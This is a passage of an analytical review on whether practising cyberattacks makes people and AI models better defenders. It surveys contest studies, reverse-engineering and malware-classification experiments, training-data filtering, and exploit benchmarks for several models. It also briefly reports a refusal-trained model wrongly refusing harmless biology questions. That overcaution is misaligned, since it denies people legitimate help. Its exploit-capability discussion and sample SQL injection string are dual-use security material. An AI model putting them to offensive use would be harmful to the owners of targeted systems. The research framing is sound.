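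Years of coding did not make it into this model. A separate model of the total attack score, which also counted ordinary bugs, did include them, but the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Experience may still matter, because many of these contestants had already programmed for more than about six years, the point after which improvement stopped in the data from Tahaei and colleagues.

Advanced tools gave no measurable advantage either. Thirty-four of the teams used automated code analysis or fuzzing (feeding a program unexpected input to see whether it crashes). Parker and colleagues point out that such tools mostly find generic errors, while the security bugs in these contests came from problems such as bad design or misused encryption. For example, fuzzing can miss a flaw that lets a banking program accept the same deposit twice, because the program doesn't crash.

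The bug counts also provide little information about false alarms. Across the three contests, teams submitted 32,246 bug reports, including those for ordinary bugs, and the checking software accepted only 43% of them. Parker and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of builders' reports with that of other teams, so the builders may have found more bugs partly because they submitted more reports.

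### Most of the non-builders had tried to build

It is hard to establish from these contests that building a program teaches people how to break one, because most of the teams in the comparison group had also tried to build. Of the 141 attacking teams, 115 had qualified as builders and 26 had not, but 18 of those 26 had tried to build a program and failed, and only eight had never tried. The analysis therefore mostly compares teams that could write a working program in two weeks with teams that could not.

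Weak programming alone could produce a lead of this size. Suppose building teaches nothing about breaking, every capable team finds 10 security bugs, and every team that failed to qualify finds 4. If the eight teams that never tried were as capable as the builders, the 26 non-builders would average 5.8 bugs:

```
(18 × 4 + 8 × 10) / 26 = 5.8
```

Parker and colleagues mention that differences in programming ability might explain their result. If so, the builders would lead by 4.2 bugs without having learned anything from building. Comparing them only with the eight teams that never tried to build would avoid part of this problem, but eight teams are too few, and they had chosen not to build.

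Even if building did help, it may have helped only with similar programs. The builders had spent two weeks working on the same specification that their targets followed. A team that had worked out how to stop someone from replaying a deposit would know to check whether other teams had done so. Teams that joined for the attack phase had to learn the bank's rules from scratch. This looks like the advantage Chromium OS reviewers had with files they knew well. A team that built the bank would not necessarily be better at finding flaws in an unrelated web shop.

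Hooshangi and colleagues and Parker and colleagues both found that people who build well tend to be good at finding flaws in similar programs, though this association is uncertain. The educators who recommend attack training claim the reverse, that practice in attacking improves defense. Neither study supports or refutes this claim, because neither measured how well people defended before and after they practiced attacking.

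### How students found each other's flaws

Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the How and the Why*, used a similar contest in a three-week undergraduate course to study how people find bugs, which bug counts do not explain. Fourteen teams spent a week building a controller for a smart home, then attacked each other's programs while repairing their own. With each attack, students had to explain their reasoning and say how hard the flaw had been to find.

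Much of the difficulty came from letting users pass on permissions. If Alice lets Bob control the lights and Bob lets Carol, Carol should lose access when Alice withdraws Bob's. Some teams never wrote a check for this. Others wrote one but misunderstood the rule, so Carol lost access even if Dan had separately given her permission. A third kind of flaw came from ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to handle an empty value.

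| Kind of flaw | Left after the build phase | Exploited | How teams usually found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 29 | 20 (69%) | While testing a related rule |
| Misunderstanding | 25 | 17 (68%) | With a test designed for that misunderstanding |
| Programming mistake | 25 | 22 (88%) | While testing for something else |

Teams found most of the mistakes by accident. One team was attacking the rules for passing on permissions when it found a flaw caused by debugging code that another team had forgotten to remove. Teams often found missing checks in much the same way. A team testing what happened when permissions went in a circle, from Alice to Bob and back to Alice, found that one command did not check permissions at all.

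Finding misunderstandings was different because students had to understand a rule well enough to guess how someone else might get it wrong. Building the same program may help most here, since anyone who has struggled with a rule knows where the difficulties are. But a builder who has misunderstood a rule may not recognize the same error in someone else's code. Fulton and colleagues could not test either possibility because all 14 teams had built the program and differed little in experience.

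Several teams learned from being attacked. One team had misunderstood what should happen when a chain of permissions breaks. After another team exploited the flaw, the first team fixed its own program and began testing other teams' programs for the same error. An instructor could probably give students much of this experience with a specific flaw by showing them a working attack on their own code, as the *Reference Monitors* assignment does.

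Students were also more thorough with other people's code than with their own. Four teams that had not tested their programs comprehensively before the deadline wrote comprehensive tests once they were attacking. Fulton and colleagues infer that these teams had lacked time or given testing a low priority, not that they had lacked the knowledge. If so, some of the good attackers in New York who wrote poor monitors may also have been able to find their own flaws but didn't look for them in time. In the review experiments by Braz and colleagues, too, people did not always use the knowledge they had.

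### Why finding a flaw is not enough

Finding a flaw can take much less work than building a program without it. One team in the smart home course made an error in how its program withdrew permissions. An attacker could exploit the error with two short scripts, but the team would have had to rewrite its whole access control system to fix it. Such repairs were particularly hard for teams that had spread their permission checks throughout the program, while a team with all its checks in one place could make a change once.

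Planning and timing also seemed to matter. The team with the fewest flaws began work on access control on the second day and had no flaws left at the end of the build phase. Another team wrote most of its access control on the eighth of nine days and introduced 20 flaws that day. Four teams with detailed designs accounted for only one of the 29 missing checks, although any misunderstandings in their designs tended to remain. With only 14 teams, these patterns could have other causes, but they involve planning and scheduling decisions that an attacker never has to make.

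In the larger contests, the odds that attackers found a security bug were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++ as for programs in languages such as Java and Go, which prevent many memory errors automatically. Successful teams often used encryption libraries that left little room for mistakes. The final model of which programs had security bugs included neither years of coding experience nor participation through the online courses.

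A contest run by MITRE gives more direct evidence about experienced hackers who had to build something secure. Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, examined 47 programs that student teams wrote for microcontrollers, the small chips that run devices such as car keys and insulin pumps. The teams had four months to design, build and attack software. The researchers also interviewed 22 participants, five of whom were very experienced in hacking contests.

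Many teams left out basic protections. Only two of the 47 turned on the marker value that guards against buffer overflows, though this takes only a compiler setting. Only four managed to stop the chip from running code that an attacker had placed in the part of memory called the stack. Two more tried, but used a setting that works on ordinary computers and has no effect on these chips. Of the 22 interviewees, 21 believed this setting would work, including all five contest veterans. One veteran said the team's plan had been "just don't have any bugs" instead of using such protections.

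The veterans evidently had not learned from hacking how to use this protection on an unfamiliar kind of chip. However, Ma and colleagues did not compare teams' attack scores with the security of their programs, so the veterans may still have built safer devices than beginners. One of the five was the only interviewee who knew that the marker value on these chips can be a fixed number, which an attacker can learn and put back in place. That participant had extensive experience with both such devices and hacking contests, so the knowledge could have come from either.

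## How working hackers, testers and malware analysts find flaws and hostile code

Professionals usually search larger and less familiar programs than contest teams do. Researchers have interviewed these professionals, watched them work and, in a few cases, tested them.

### Hackers and software testers describe the same search

For *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) interviewed 15 hackers and 10 software testers. Most of the hackers had worked as bug hunters or penetration testers. The testers looked for bugs of every kind in their own companies' software before release. The hackers therefore had far more offensive experience.

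To Votipka's surprise, the two groups described searching in much the same way. They first gather background, such as earlier bug reports and the age of the code. Then they work out how the program operates, identify every place where a user can influence it (the attack surface), and try inputs to see whether the program mishandles any. They repeat the last three steps until they recognize a vulnerability, which they report to the developers.

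The groups differed more in what they knew to look for. In the online shop, the search box is an obvious part of the attack surface, but a name that the shop imports from a customer's social media account is easier to overlook. Ten hackers and four testers mentioned such indirect inputs. One tester learned about them by accident, after finding a flaw in how a program handled logins through LinkedIn. From then on, she checked logins through other sites too.

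Votipka attributes the hackers' advantage to having seen a wider variety of vulnerabilities. The interviewees mentioned these ways of learning:

| Way of learning | Testers (of 10) | Hackers (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking contests and exercises | 4 | 13 |
| Searching real programs as a hobby | 3 | 11 |
| Reading vulnerability reports on a range of programs | 1 | 15 |
| Teaching from more experienced people | 10 | 13 |
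| Academic courses | 2 | 6 |

Hackers practiced more, but they also read more, and reading reports does not require attacking anything. One hacker spent a summer on a complex program without success, read bug reports about similar programs, and found a vulnerability about a month after returning to the original program.

The hackers wrote exploits mainly to convince companies that a flaw was real and serious, since, unlike the testers, they could not walk over to the developers' desks. Writing exploits seems to have had less to do with finding flaws. One specialist in phone firmware sent complete exploits to companies with little security expertise, but told companies he knew well only which part of the code was wrong. He could evidently find a flaw without exploiting it, though writing past exploits may have taught him what to look for.

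Interviews can show how people think they search, but not who finds more flaws. The hackers rated their own skill at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and the testers at 2.5. But three of the ten testers said they had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, compared with two of the 15 hackers, and one tester who reported more than 100 rated their own skill at zero. These totals are not a good measure of skill either, because some kinds of software have many simple flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws any of the interviewees missed. People who describe their searches similarly can also differ in detail, such as in the order in which Mink's students seem to have checked a machine.

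### Reverse engineers look for familiar patterns

Observation avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to recreate a recent analysis while sharing their screens. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analyzed malware, and one did both.

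They began with an overview, usually by listing the pieces of text in the program and the system functions it calls. Next they scanned the parts that looked promising for familiar patterns and formed hypotheses about what those parts did. Then they tested specific hypotheses, mostly by running the program under controlled conditions. The results raised new questions, so they returned to scanning.

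In one study, a participant examining a card game came across a short function with no helpful names. He started reading it line by line, but soon noticed that one variable counted from 0 to 51 and another from 0 to 4. He concluded that the function dealt with a deck of cards and a poker hand, and moved on. A malware analyst saw a list of well-known websites followed by attempts to connect to each one, and recognized a check for whether the infected machine was online. Nobody in the study read more than 50 lines one by one. When their experience didn't help, participants used simple rules, such as starting with the largest function.

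In a study by Votipka and colleagues, people who looked for vulnerabilities and people who analyzed malware worked in the same way, which gives some support to the idea that offensive skills carry over to defense. But the vulnerability finders concentrated on how programs manage memory, while the malware analysts concentrated on network connections. If expertise consists largely of recognizing patterns, as it does in chess, then a vulnerability finder who takes up malware analysis would keep the method but have to learn many new patterns. The researchers did not test whether anyone could make that switch. They also included no beginners, so their study cannot show which habits make experts better.

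### Experts and novices reading unfamiliar machine code

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) compared experts with novices directly. Its 72 participants worked out what input would make each of two small programs print a success message. They had only the machine code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. A website showed one block of instructions at a time and blurred the rest, so the researchers could record exactly what each person read and for how long. Of the 155 blocks in the two programs, 94 mattered for the solution.

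| | 33 experts | 39 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks never opened (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |

The difference in time is partly circular, because the researchers counted everybody who finished within 172 minutes as an expert. They chose that cutoff because it was the slowest time among people who said they did this work often or usually. The other rows may therefore partly describe how fast solvers differ from slow ones. A better comparison groups participants only by how often they had said beforehand that they did such work. On that four-point scale, the lowest group took 301 minutes on average, the next 233, the third 86, and the three people at the top 40. Practice probably accounts for some of this difference,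 but people who are good at reverse engineering are also more likely to keep doing it.

Mantovani and colleagues consider the ability to ignore irrelevant code one of the essential differences between experts and novices, but judging by their timings, it saved little time. The median times for each function in the second program add up to 57 minutes for experts and 210 for novices. Experts spent about 5 minutes on the five of the 14 functions that were irrelevant to the solution, and novices about 18, which explains only 13 of the 153 minutes between the two groups. The other nine functions also contained a few blocks that people could skip, but most of the gap must come from code that everybody had to understand. Novices were especially slow with unusual instructions and with code that handled data structures in memory. Discarding code early may matter much more in a program with thousands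 of functions.

The route people took through the code had no significant effect on solving time. Most experts and most novices started at the beginning of the program and followed the order in which it runs. Some experts started from the success message and worked backward. Only novices went through the functions one after another regardless of how they were connected (four in the first program and eight in the second).

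All the hacking contest players ended up in the expert group. The researchers had invited players from leading teams who usually solved hard reverse engineering puzzles, and had modeled the two programs on such puzzles, so these players had a lot of experience with this kind of task. The experiment measured how well people understand code, which both attackers and defenders need to do. The programs contained no hostile code, and participants did not have to find a vulnerability.

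### Judging whether a program is malicious

Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) studied a defensive task in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*. Their 38 experts worked or did research in malware analysis, and their 72 novices had taken a course or had some practice but no years of experience in the field. Everyone judged the same 20 programs, 11 malicious and nine benign, from reports on what each file contained and what it did when it ran in an isolated test environment. Each report had 15 sections, such as network activity or files changed, and all were hidden until participants spent points to open them, so the researchers could see what information they wanted.

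| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments out of 20 | 16.1 (80.5%) | 13.7 (68.5%) |
| Malicious programs caught (recall) | 85% | 75% |
| Benign programs called malicious | 26% | 43% |
| Precision | 80% | 68% |
| Average time | 29 minutes | 44 minutes |

The middle three rows are calculated from the average error counts that Aonzo and colleagues report. Experts caught more malicious programs and raised fewer false alarms, so they were not simply more suspicious.

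Experts and novices opened about the same number of report sections, roughly four per program, and mostly the same ones: network activity, antivirus results, processes started, files touched and the digital signature. The experts learned more from them in less time, so telling novices where to look would probably not have helped much. In the study of web server logs by Layman and colleagues, by contrast, strong and weak performers relied on different fields.

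Experts and novices differed most when the antivirus results were misleading. Five antivirus products wrongly flagged a harmless program that shows how much disk space files take up. Among participants who looked at those results, 23 of 28 experts still judged the program correctly, but only 20 of 61 novices did. The experts knew that antivirus products make mistakes, and they could have noticed that the program read many files but changed none. Developers with tool experience showed the same kind of skill in the experiment by Baca and colleagues.

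Knowledge of malicious software could also mislead the experts. More than half of them misjudged a harmless program that the researchers had written to open websites with keyboard shortcuts. The program had to intercept keystrokes, as programs that steal passwords do.

Aonzo and colleagues found no significant correlation between experts' years of experience and their results. But the five experts with at least ten years of experience made only two or three mistakes each and averaged 17.6 correct answers, compared with 16.1 for all experts. With 38 experts, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.44 or larger, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from long experience.

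The researchers also trained two machine-learning classifiers on 21,944 reports, half of them on malicious programs. One, which combined many decision trees, classified 17 of the 20 programs correctly, and the other, a neural network, classified 16. Both were given everything in each report at once except the antivirus information. Both relied most on the resources stored inside a file, such as icons, which the experts consulted least. People mostly preferred evidence of what a program did, while the classifiers made more use of what the file contained.

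In a further test, the researchers retrained the classifiers on the seven report sections that experts used most, and tested them on 13 of the programs using only the information that the five best experts had opened. The experts had judged all 13 correctly, while each classifier got five right. The comparison favored the experts, because the researchers picked the best ones and filled the gaps in the classifiers' data with the most common values. The experts could also draw on knowledge from outside the report. Both classifiers missed a malicious program that contacted a suspicious web address, and every expert who judged it correctly had looked at its network activity.

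### The missing measurement

The experts in this last experiment had a very specific kind of defensive experience, malware analysis. Some may have been skilled attackers too, but the researchers recorded only their jobs, ages and years in malware analysis. Some of the novices were beginner players of hacking contests, whereas all the contest players in the machine code experiment counted as experts. We can therefore learn little about attack practice from the average for "experts" in either study.

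Researchers have recorded attack practice in detail for other purposes. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of 62 volunteers at Meta, 31 of whom qualified as offensive experts through professional attack work, contests or certificates in practical hacking. The study measured how far and how fast the volunteers got in hacking challenges, with and without help from a language model, but included no detection tasks.

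The closest study on the defensive side is *How It's Made*, the experiment on writing intrusion detection rules, in which the researchers also asked the 60 participants about contest experience. Neither offensive knowledge, which is not the same as practice, nor any other kind of prior knowledge significantly predicted how accurate the rules were or how long they took to write. However, a study of 60 people has 80% power to detect even a simple correlation only if it is about 0.35 or larger, and all participants had received about an hour of training on the task.

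No published study appears to have measured how people's hacking certificates, bug bounty records or contest ranks relate to their success at detecting flawed code, hostile programs or intrusions, while controlling for other security experience. Nobody can therefore say how much experienced attackers' practice in attacking contributes to their defensive performance.

A bug bounty record would be an awkward measure by itself because it counts the flaws a person has found. People with long records should do well in a code review for that reason alone, and so should testers who have found just as many. A better study would record finding and exploiting separately. It could compare bug hunters who routinely write exploits with others who have reported as many flaws of the same kinds but usually just describe them. Both groups would review the same unfamiliar code and judge the same alerts, knowing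 they were looking for security problems. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would again take about 64 people per group, nearly twice the number of experts in either of the two experiments.

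## What the human studies can and cannot say about AI models

AI developers face a similar question when they choose what to train a model on. The training text for a language model normally includes hacking tutorials, exploit code and reports on past break-ins. A developer could remove this material to make the model less helpful to criminals, but would still want it to review code and sort alerts. The human studies look like useful evidence because they seem to show how much defenders gain from attack practice.

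### Removing a subject from the training data

The clearest example of such filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of facts that might help someone build a biological weapon. They searched every training document for a list of terms such as "pathogen". The strict version of the filter removed every document with enough of these terms to raise concern, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents during the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The researchers then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

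On one form of the test, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the hazardous material, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. A few hundred steps of further training had defeated earlier safeguards, but the filtering remained largely effective through 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text.

However, O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with the hazardous material. Defensive security is probably about as close to attacking as virology is to biological weapons, so the experiment does not show that filtering out material on attacks would leave defensive skill intact. Filtering can damage useful abilities within the removed field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that filtering made one protein model,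 ESM3-open, substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins.

The online shop example shows the overlap in security. An IDS rule that catches the attack may contain the text `' OR '1'='1`, and the server's log will contain it too. A textbook page that tells programmers to send the query and the name separately usually explains what happens if they don't. A crude keyword filter could remove the rule, the log and the textbook page.

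### Three inferences from people to models

Some people recognize attacks well without having practiced them, and even one such person is enough to show that recognition does not require attack practice. In the first review experiment by Braz and colleagues, most of the people who reviewed the code with the SQL injection found it, although hardly any participants attacked systems for a living. Some may have hacked as a hobby, which the researchers did not record, but it is hard to believe that all the successful reviewers had practiced attacks. The conclusion is therefore very probably true of a famous flaw in a short piece of code. The experiment does not show how well people without practice do on harder flaws, or whether current training methods would give a model the same ability. The reviewers had also almost certainly heard of SQL injection, while a model trained on heavily filtered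 data might never have encountered it.

Attack practice added little in experiments, but Mink's experiment cannot support the more ambitious claim that removing attack text would do a model little harm. Both groups heard the same lectures about attacks, and only their exercises differed. Filtering attack text out of the training data is more like canceling the lectures. The closest equivalent to Mink's comparison would be to let the model read about attacks but not train it on hacking problems. The limited evidence on lectures suggests that they matter, since reviewers found the famous SQL injection about three times as often as a less famous flaw, although the two also looked different in the code.

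There is also no good reason to expect effects of the same size in people and models. Mink's two groups differed by less than five hours of exercises. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes practice on a much larger scale. The model receives a program and a description of a known bug, and must write an input that triggers it. Software then checks whether the program crashed in the right way and place, and rewards the model if it did. A public collection supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs for this purpose. A person who reproduced one bug every working day would need about 40 years to get through 10,000.

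Other differences might make attack training less important for models. A model does not get tired after hundreds of reviews, as some Chromium OS reviewers may have. If hackers do better partly because they look for security flaws out of habit, a developer can get much of that benefit by adding a sentence to every request that tells the model to look for them.

Models also use the same parameters for attack, defense and everything else, so training meant to change one ability can damage others. A biologist, by contrast, can decide never to discuss weapons without becoming worse at answering questions about history. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions. Ordinary refusal training cut its correct answers to these questions from 79% to 2%, but its average score on general biology, virology and non-science subjects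 also fell, from 80% to 48%, partly because it refused many harmless questions too.

### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a comparison between Anthropic's models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic did not deliberately train that model on cybersecurity tasks. The card compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, which has stronger hacking abilities.

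In one test, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, a model gets about 830 entry points into open-source programs and no hints. It has to find a flaw and then get as far as it can toward taking control of the program. In another, based on the Firefox browser, it gets a set of known crashes and has to turn one into a working exploit. In a third, ExploitBench, it has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

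| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: entry points with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control, of 250 attempts | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits, of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that the company presents this gap as deliberate. These reports do not establish that a model can learn to find flaws without any attack training.

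The OSS-Fuzz result gives that idea some support. The models had to find the flaws themselves, and Opus 5 did so about as often as Mythos 5. But finding a flaw meant producing an input that crashed the program, and *MiMo-V2.6* calls the similar task of reproducing a known bug a foundational offensive skill. A code reviewer has to recognize a flaw by reading, and also avoid reporting harmless code, which this test did not measure. The remaining fifth of the entry points may also have been too hard for both models, in which case the test could not have shown a difference between them.

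The Firefox result is much weaker evidence about finding flaws than Anthropic suggests, because an earlier model had already found the crashes and partial success meant taking the first step toward an exploit. The gap in full exploits is more convincing on Firefox than on OSS-Fuzz. The Firefox gap, 221 against 131, is far too large to attribute to chance. On OSS-Fuzz the split was 13 to 4, and two equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about one time in 20.

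Nobody can say how much of these differences came from cybersecurity training, because the two models also differ in other ways. A newer comparison has the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz, but Mythos 5.1 is also a later and generally stronger model.

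Opus 5's training data probably included a lot of text about attacks, since it drew on public text from the internet. Anthropic describes its filtering of that text only in general terms. Opus 5 is therefore more like a student who attended Mink's lectures but skipped the attack exercises than one who had never heard of an attack.

Opus 5 could still carry out attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an early version try to break into a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5, but the network was undefended and the model started with access to it. The Decoder reports that the institute increasingly sees such skills emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Leaving out attack exercises may therefore do less to prevent attacks than a developer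 would hope.

### Models trained mainly for attack or for defense

A more direct test would take one model, give one copy attack training and another copy defense training, and then compare how well they detect flaws. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, came close. Their company, SuperIntel, trained an "attack" model and a "defense" model from the same open model with 80 billion parameters. They tested the defense model on 150 pieces of code, of which 78 were vulnerable, alongside six general models from spring 2026. Three of the results were:

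| Model | Vulnerable code identified (of 78) | Harmless code flagged (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel defense model | 66 | 7 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |

The defense model raised the fewest false alarms, but its developers had trained it to call code harmless when in doubt, and Sonnet found more flaws. Its lead over Codex is six correct answers out of 150, which could easily be chance.

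Dahiya and colleagues did not report how the attack model did on this test, which is the comparison that matters here. Running it would have taken little time, since the defense model finished all 150 pieces of code in under two minutes. They argue that no single model can be optimized for both roles, because a model that avoids false alarms will refuse to write exploits. But caution in judging code is different from refusing to write exploits, and a developer could presumably train a model to be cautious in judging code and still willing to write exploits. The defense model also had some attack knowledge, because both models' training examples came from a collection of paired attack and defense sequences, with a different emphasis for each model.

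Other researchers have given a model extra training in attack only. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), training on just 486 recorded solutions to hacking contest problems raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on such problems from 22.0% to 31.9%. Testing that model on code review before and after this training would show whether attack practice carries over to defense.

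The choice of review test would matter. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests whether models trained on detection learn how flaws work or only what flawed code tends to look like. In one strict test, models had to tell vulnerable code from its repaired version. Training raised one model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 38% to 54%. If half the samples are vulnerable, guessing at random gives an F1 of about 50%, and calling everything vulnerable gives 67%. So the trained model still had trouble making the distinction a reviewer most needs to make. An easier test could make attack training look useful because the training had taught the model to flag certain functions, whether or not the programmer had used them safely.

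### Weakening a model's attack knowledge

Developers can also try to suppress attack knowledge after a model has learned it. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), further training greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive cybersecurity and barely changed its performance on questions about ordinary computing. This is encouraging for developers who want to withhold attack detail. But the computing questions test more general knowledge than code review requires, so a model could do well on them and still have lost some of its ability to spot an attack.

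Lee and colleagues found a hint that hazardous knowledge can help a model recognize which questions to refuse. During training, they placed a special marker before hazardous sentences and taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Users never get the marker, so the model refuses their hazardous questions. It answered only 18% of the hazardous questions correctly but scored 74% on general subjects, compared with 48% after ordinary refusal training. The method also compared well with others when the experiment was repeated with cybersecurity questions.

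They then randomly assigned the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones from a neighboring field (a correlation of 0.54). This task is a little like alert triage, where an analyst also has to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones that look similar.

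The experiment is far from showing that attack knowledge improves intrusion detection. It tested biology questions, and with 24 runs the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The models with less hazardous knowledge had also been trained on more false answers, which could have impaired them in ways that filtering hazardous material out of the training data would not.

O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' finding that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behavior, which suggests that a model may need to learn about such behavior to avoid it. They suspect that this applies to general tendencies, such as toxicity, and not to precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Recognizing attacks seems to involve both precise facts and general principles. An analyst may need to know the exact text that a particular exploit leaves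 in a log, but can often work out from general principles that a program should not paste a visitor's text into a command. If that is right, filtering might hurt alert triage more than code review.

### Attack and defense on the same systems

Some benchmarks score offense and defense on the same software. In *BountyBench* (2025), AI agents try to detect, exploit and patch 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Together, the agents completed patching tasks worth $14,793.50 and detection tasks worth $5,825. When patching, they worked from a report that had already identified the flaw, which may explain some of the difference. People had the same advantage in the study by Tahaei and colleagues when they chose a repair for a highlighted line. The dollar amounts also depend on what each company paid, so they do not show that agents were two and a half times as good at patching as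 at detection.

These figures describe the models of early 2025, and such results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the best published score on CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known flaws, was about 29%. By July, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark because the best models scored at or near the maximum.

A benchmark of this kind cannot show whether attack skill causes defensive skill, even if it tests current models. A model that is good at both may simply be better at programming, as the best students in Hooshangi and colleagues' course may have been. To find out, researchers would have to vary a model's attack training and see whether its detection score changes.

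Trials comparing AI agents with human professionals have so far looked mostly at attack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten security professionals and several AI agents searched for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were good at working through many machines systematically and at pursuing several attacks at once. Some versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. But the agents reported more false positives than the professionals. That weakness would matter even more in alert triage, where real attacks are rare. A similar trial in which both groups judged alerts from that network would be more informative about defense, especially if the researchers recorded each professional's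 offensive experience.

### Must a defensive model be able to attack?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for attack training in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that small and obscure systems have rarely been worth a tailored attack because skilled attackers were scarce, but AI agents can try thousands of such systems at little cost and need to succeed only occasionally. In their view, defenders will have to predict which weaknesses these agents would exploit, and can best do so by running attacking agents against their own systems first.

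They also doubt that filtering would stop anyone, because many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works, and an agent can look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues' own results support the point about looking things up, since their filtered models could answer hazardous questions well when given the relevant passage. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the point about reasoning. Complete filtering makes a model statistically independent of the particular texts the developer removed, but the remaining text may still support the same harmful task.

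This argument complicates the case for attack training. If a model can work out attacks from general knowledge of software, a defensive model can probably do so too, and filtering out attack text would do it little harm. Attack text can be unnecessary for attackers but essential for defenders only if the two need different things from it. They might, since an attacker has time to work out one exploit, while an analyst has to recognize many kinds of attack quickly.

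Zhuo and colleagues propose confining attacking agents to closely monitored test networks and passing what these agents learn to agents that can only defend. Despite their paper's title, they do not want every defensive model to be a hacker. If the proposal works, some agent still has to practice attacking, but it need not be the model that reviews the code.

There are several ways to withhold attack detail without leaving defenders helpless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and give trusted users a version that can consult a database of it. This would help a defender who already suspects a certain attack more than one who doesn't know there is anything to look up. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as the safer option while later safeguards remain unreliable, and reports that a developer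 could put dual-use material back fairly efficiently.

A company can also leave the knowledge in the model and restrict who may use it. Anthropic's access program for security work has one tier for defensive tasks, such as malware analysis and alert triage, and another for authorized penetration testing. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be studying. Such restrictions let a developer avoid deciding whether defense requires attack knowledge.

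They do not work for models that anyone can download and modify. Developers of these open-weight models have to decide before release what the model should know, so they have the most to gain from an experiment on how filtering affects defense.

### An experiment with four training sets

Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of training on descriptions of attacks from the effect of training on working exploits. Researchers could train models of the same design on four versions of the same text: one with both, one with only the descriptions, one with only the exploits, and one with neither. Descriptions would include textbook chapters and incident reports. Exploits would include attack code and recorded contest solutions, without commentary. All four versions would keep ordinary programming text and rules for writing secure code, with explanations of the attacks edited out where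 necessary. The researchers would replace the removed text with other technical text so that every model was trained on the same amount, and no model would get reward-based training on hacking problems.

Each model would then take three tests. For detection, it would judge flawed code and its repaired version. For triage, it would judge a set of alerts, only a few of them real. It would do this both with and without notes on what is normal on the network, because Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's experiment suggests that situated knowledge matters for triage. For exploitation, it would try to turn known flaws into working attacks. Results from the first two tests should include both recall and precision.

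The invented results below show why all four sets are needed. They leave out triage and assume that the models raise false alarms equally often.

| Attack material in the training text | Flaws detected | Exploits completed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and exploits | 80% | 60% |
| Descriptions only | 78% | 35% |
| Exploits only | 70% | 50% |
| Neither | 55% | 20% |

In this example, exploits add only 2 percentage points to detection for a model that has read descriptions, but 15 points for one that hasn't. Researchers who compared only the first two rows might conclude that attack material hardly matters for defense and remove all of it, which would lower detection by 25 points. Using Mink's result to justify filtering is the same mistake. The numbers would instead support removing the exploits and keeping the descriptions, which lowers detection by 2 points and exploitation by 25.

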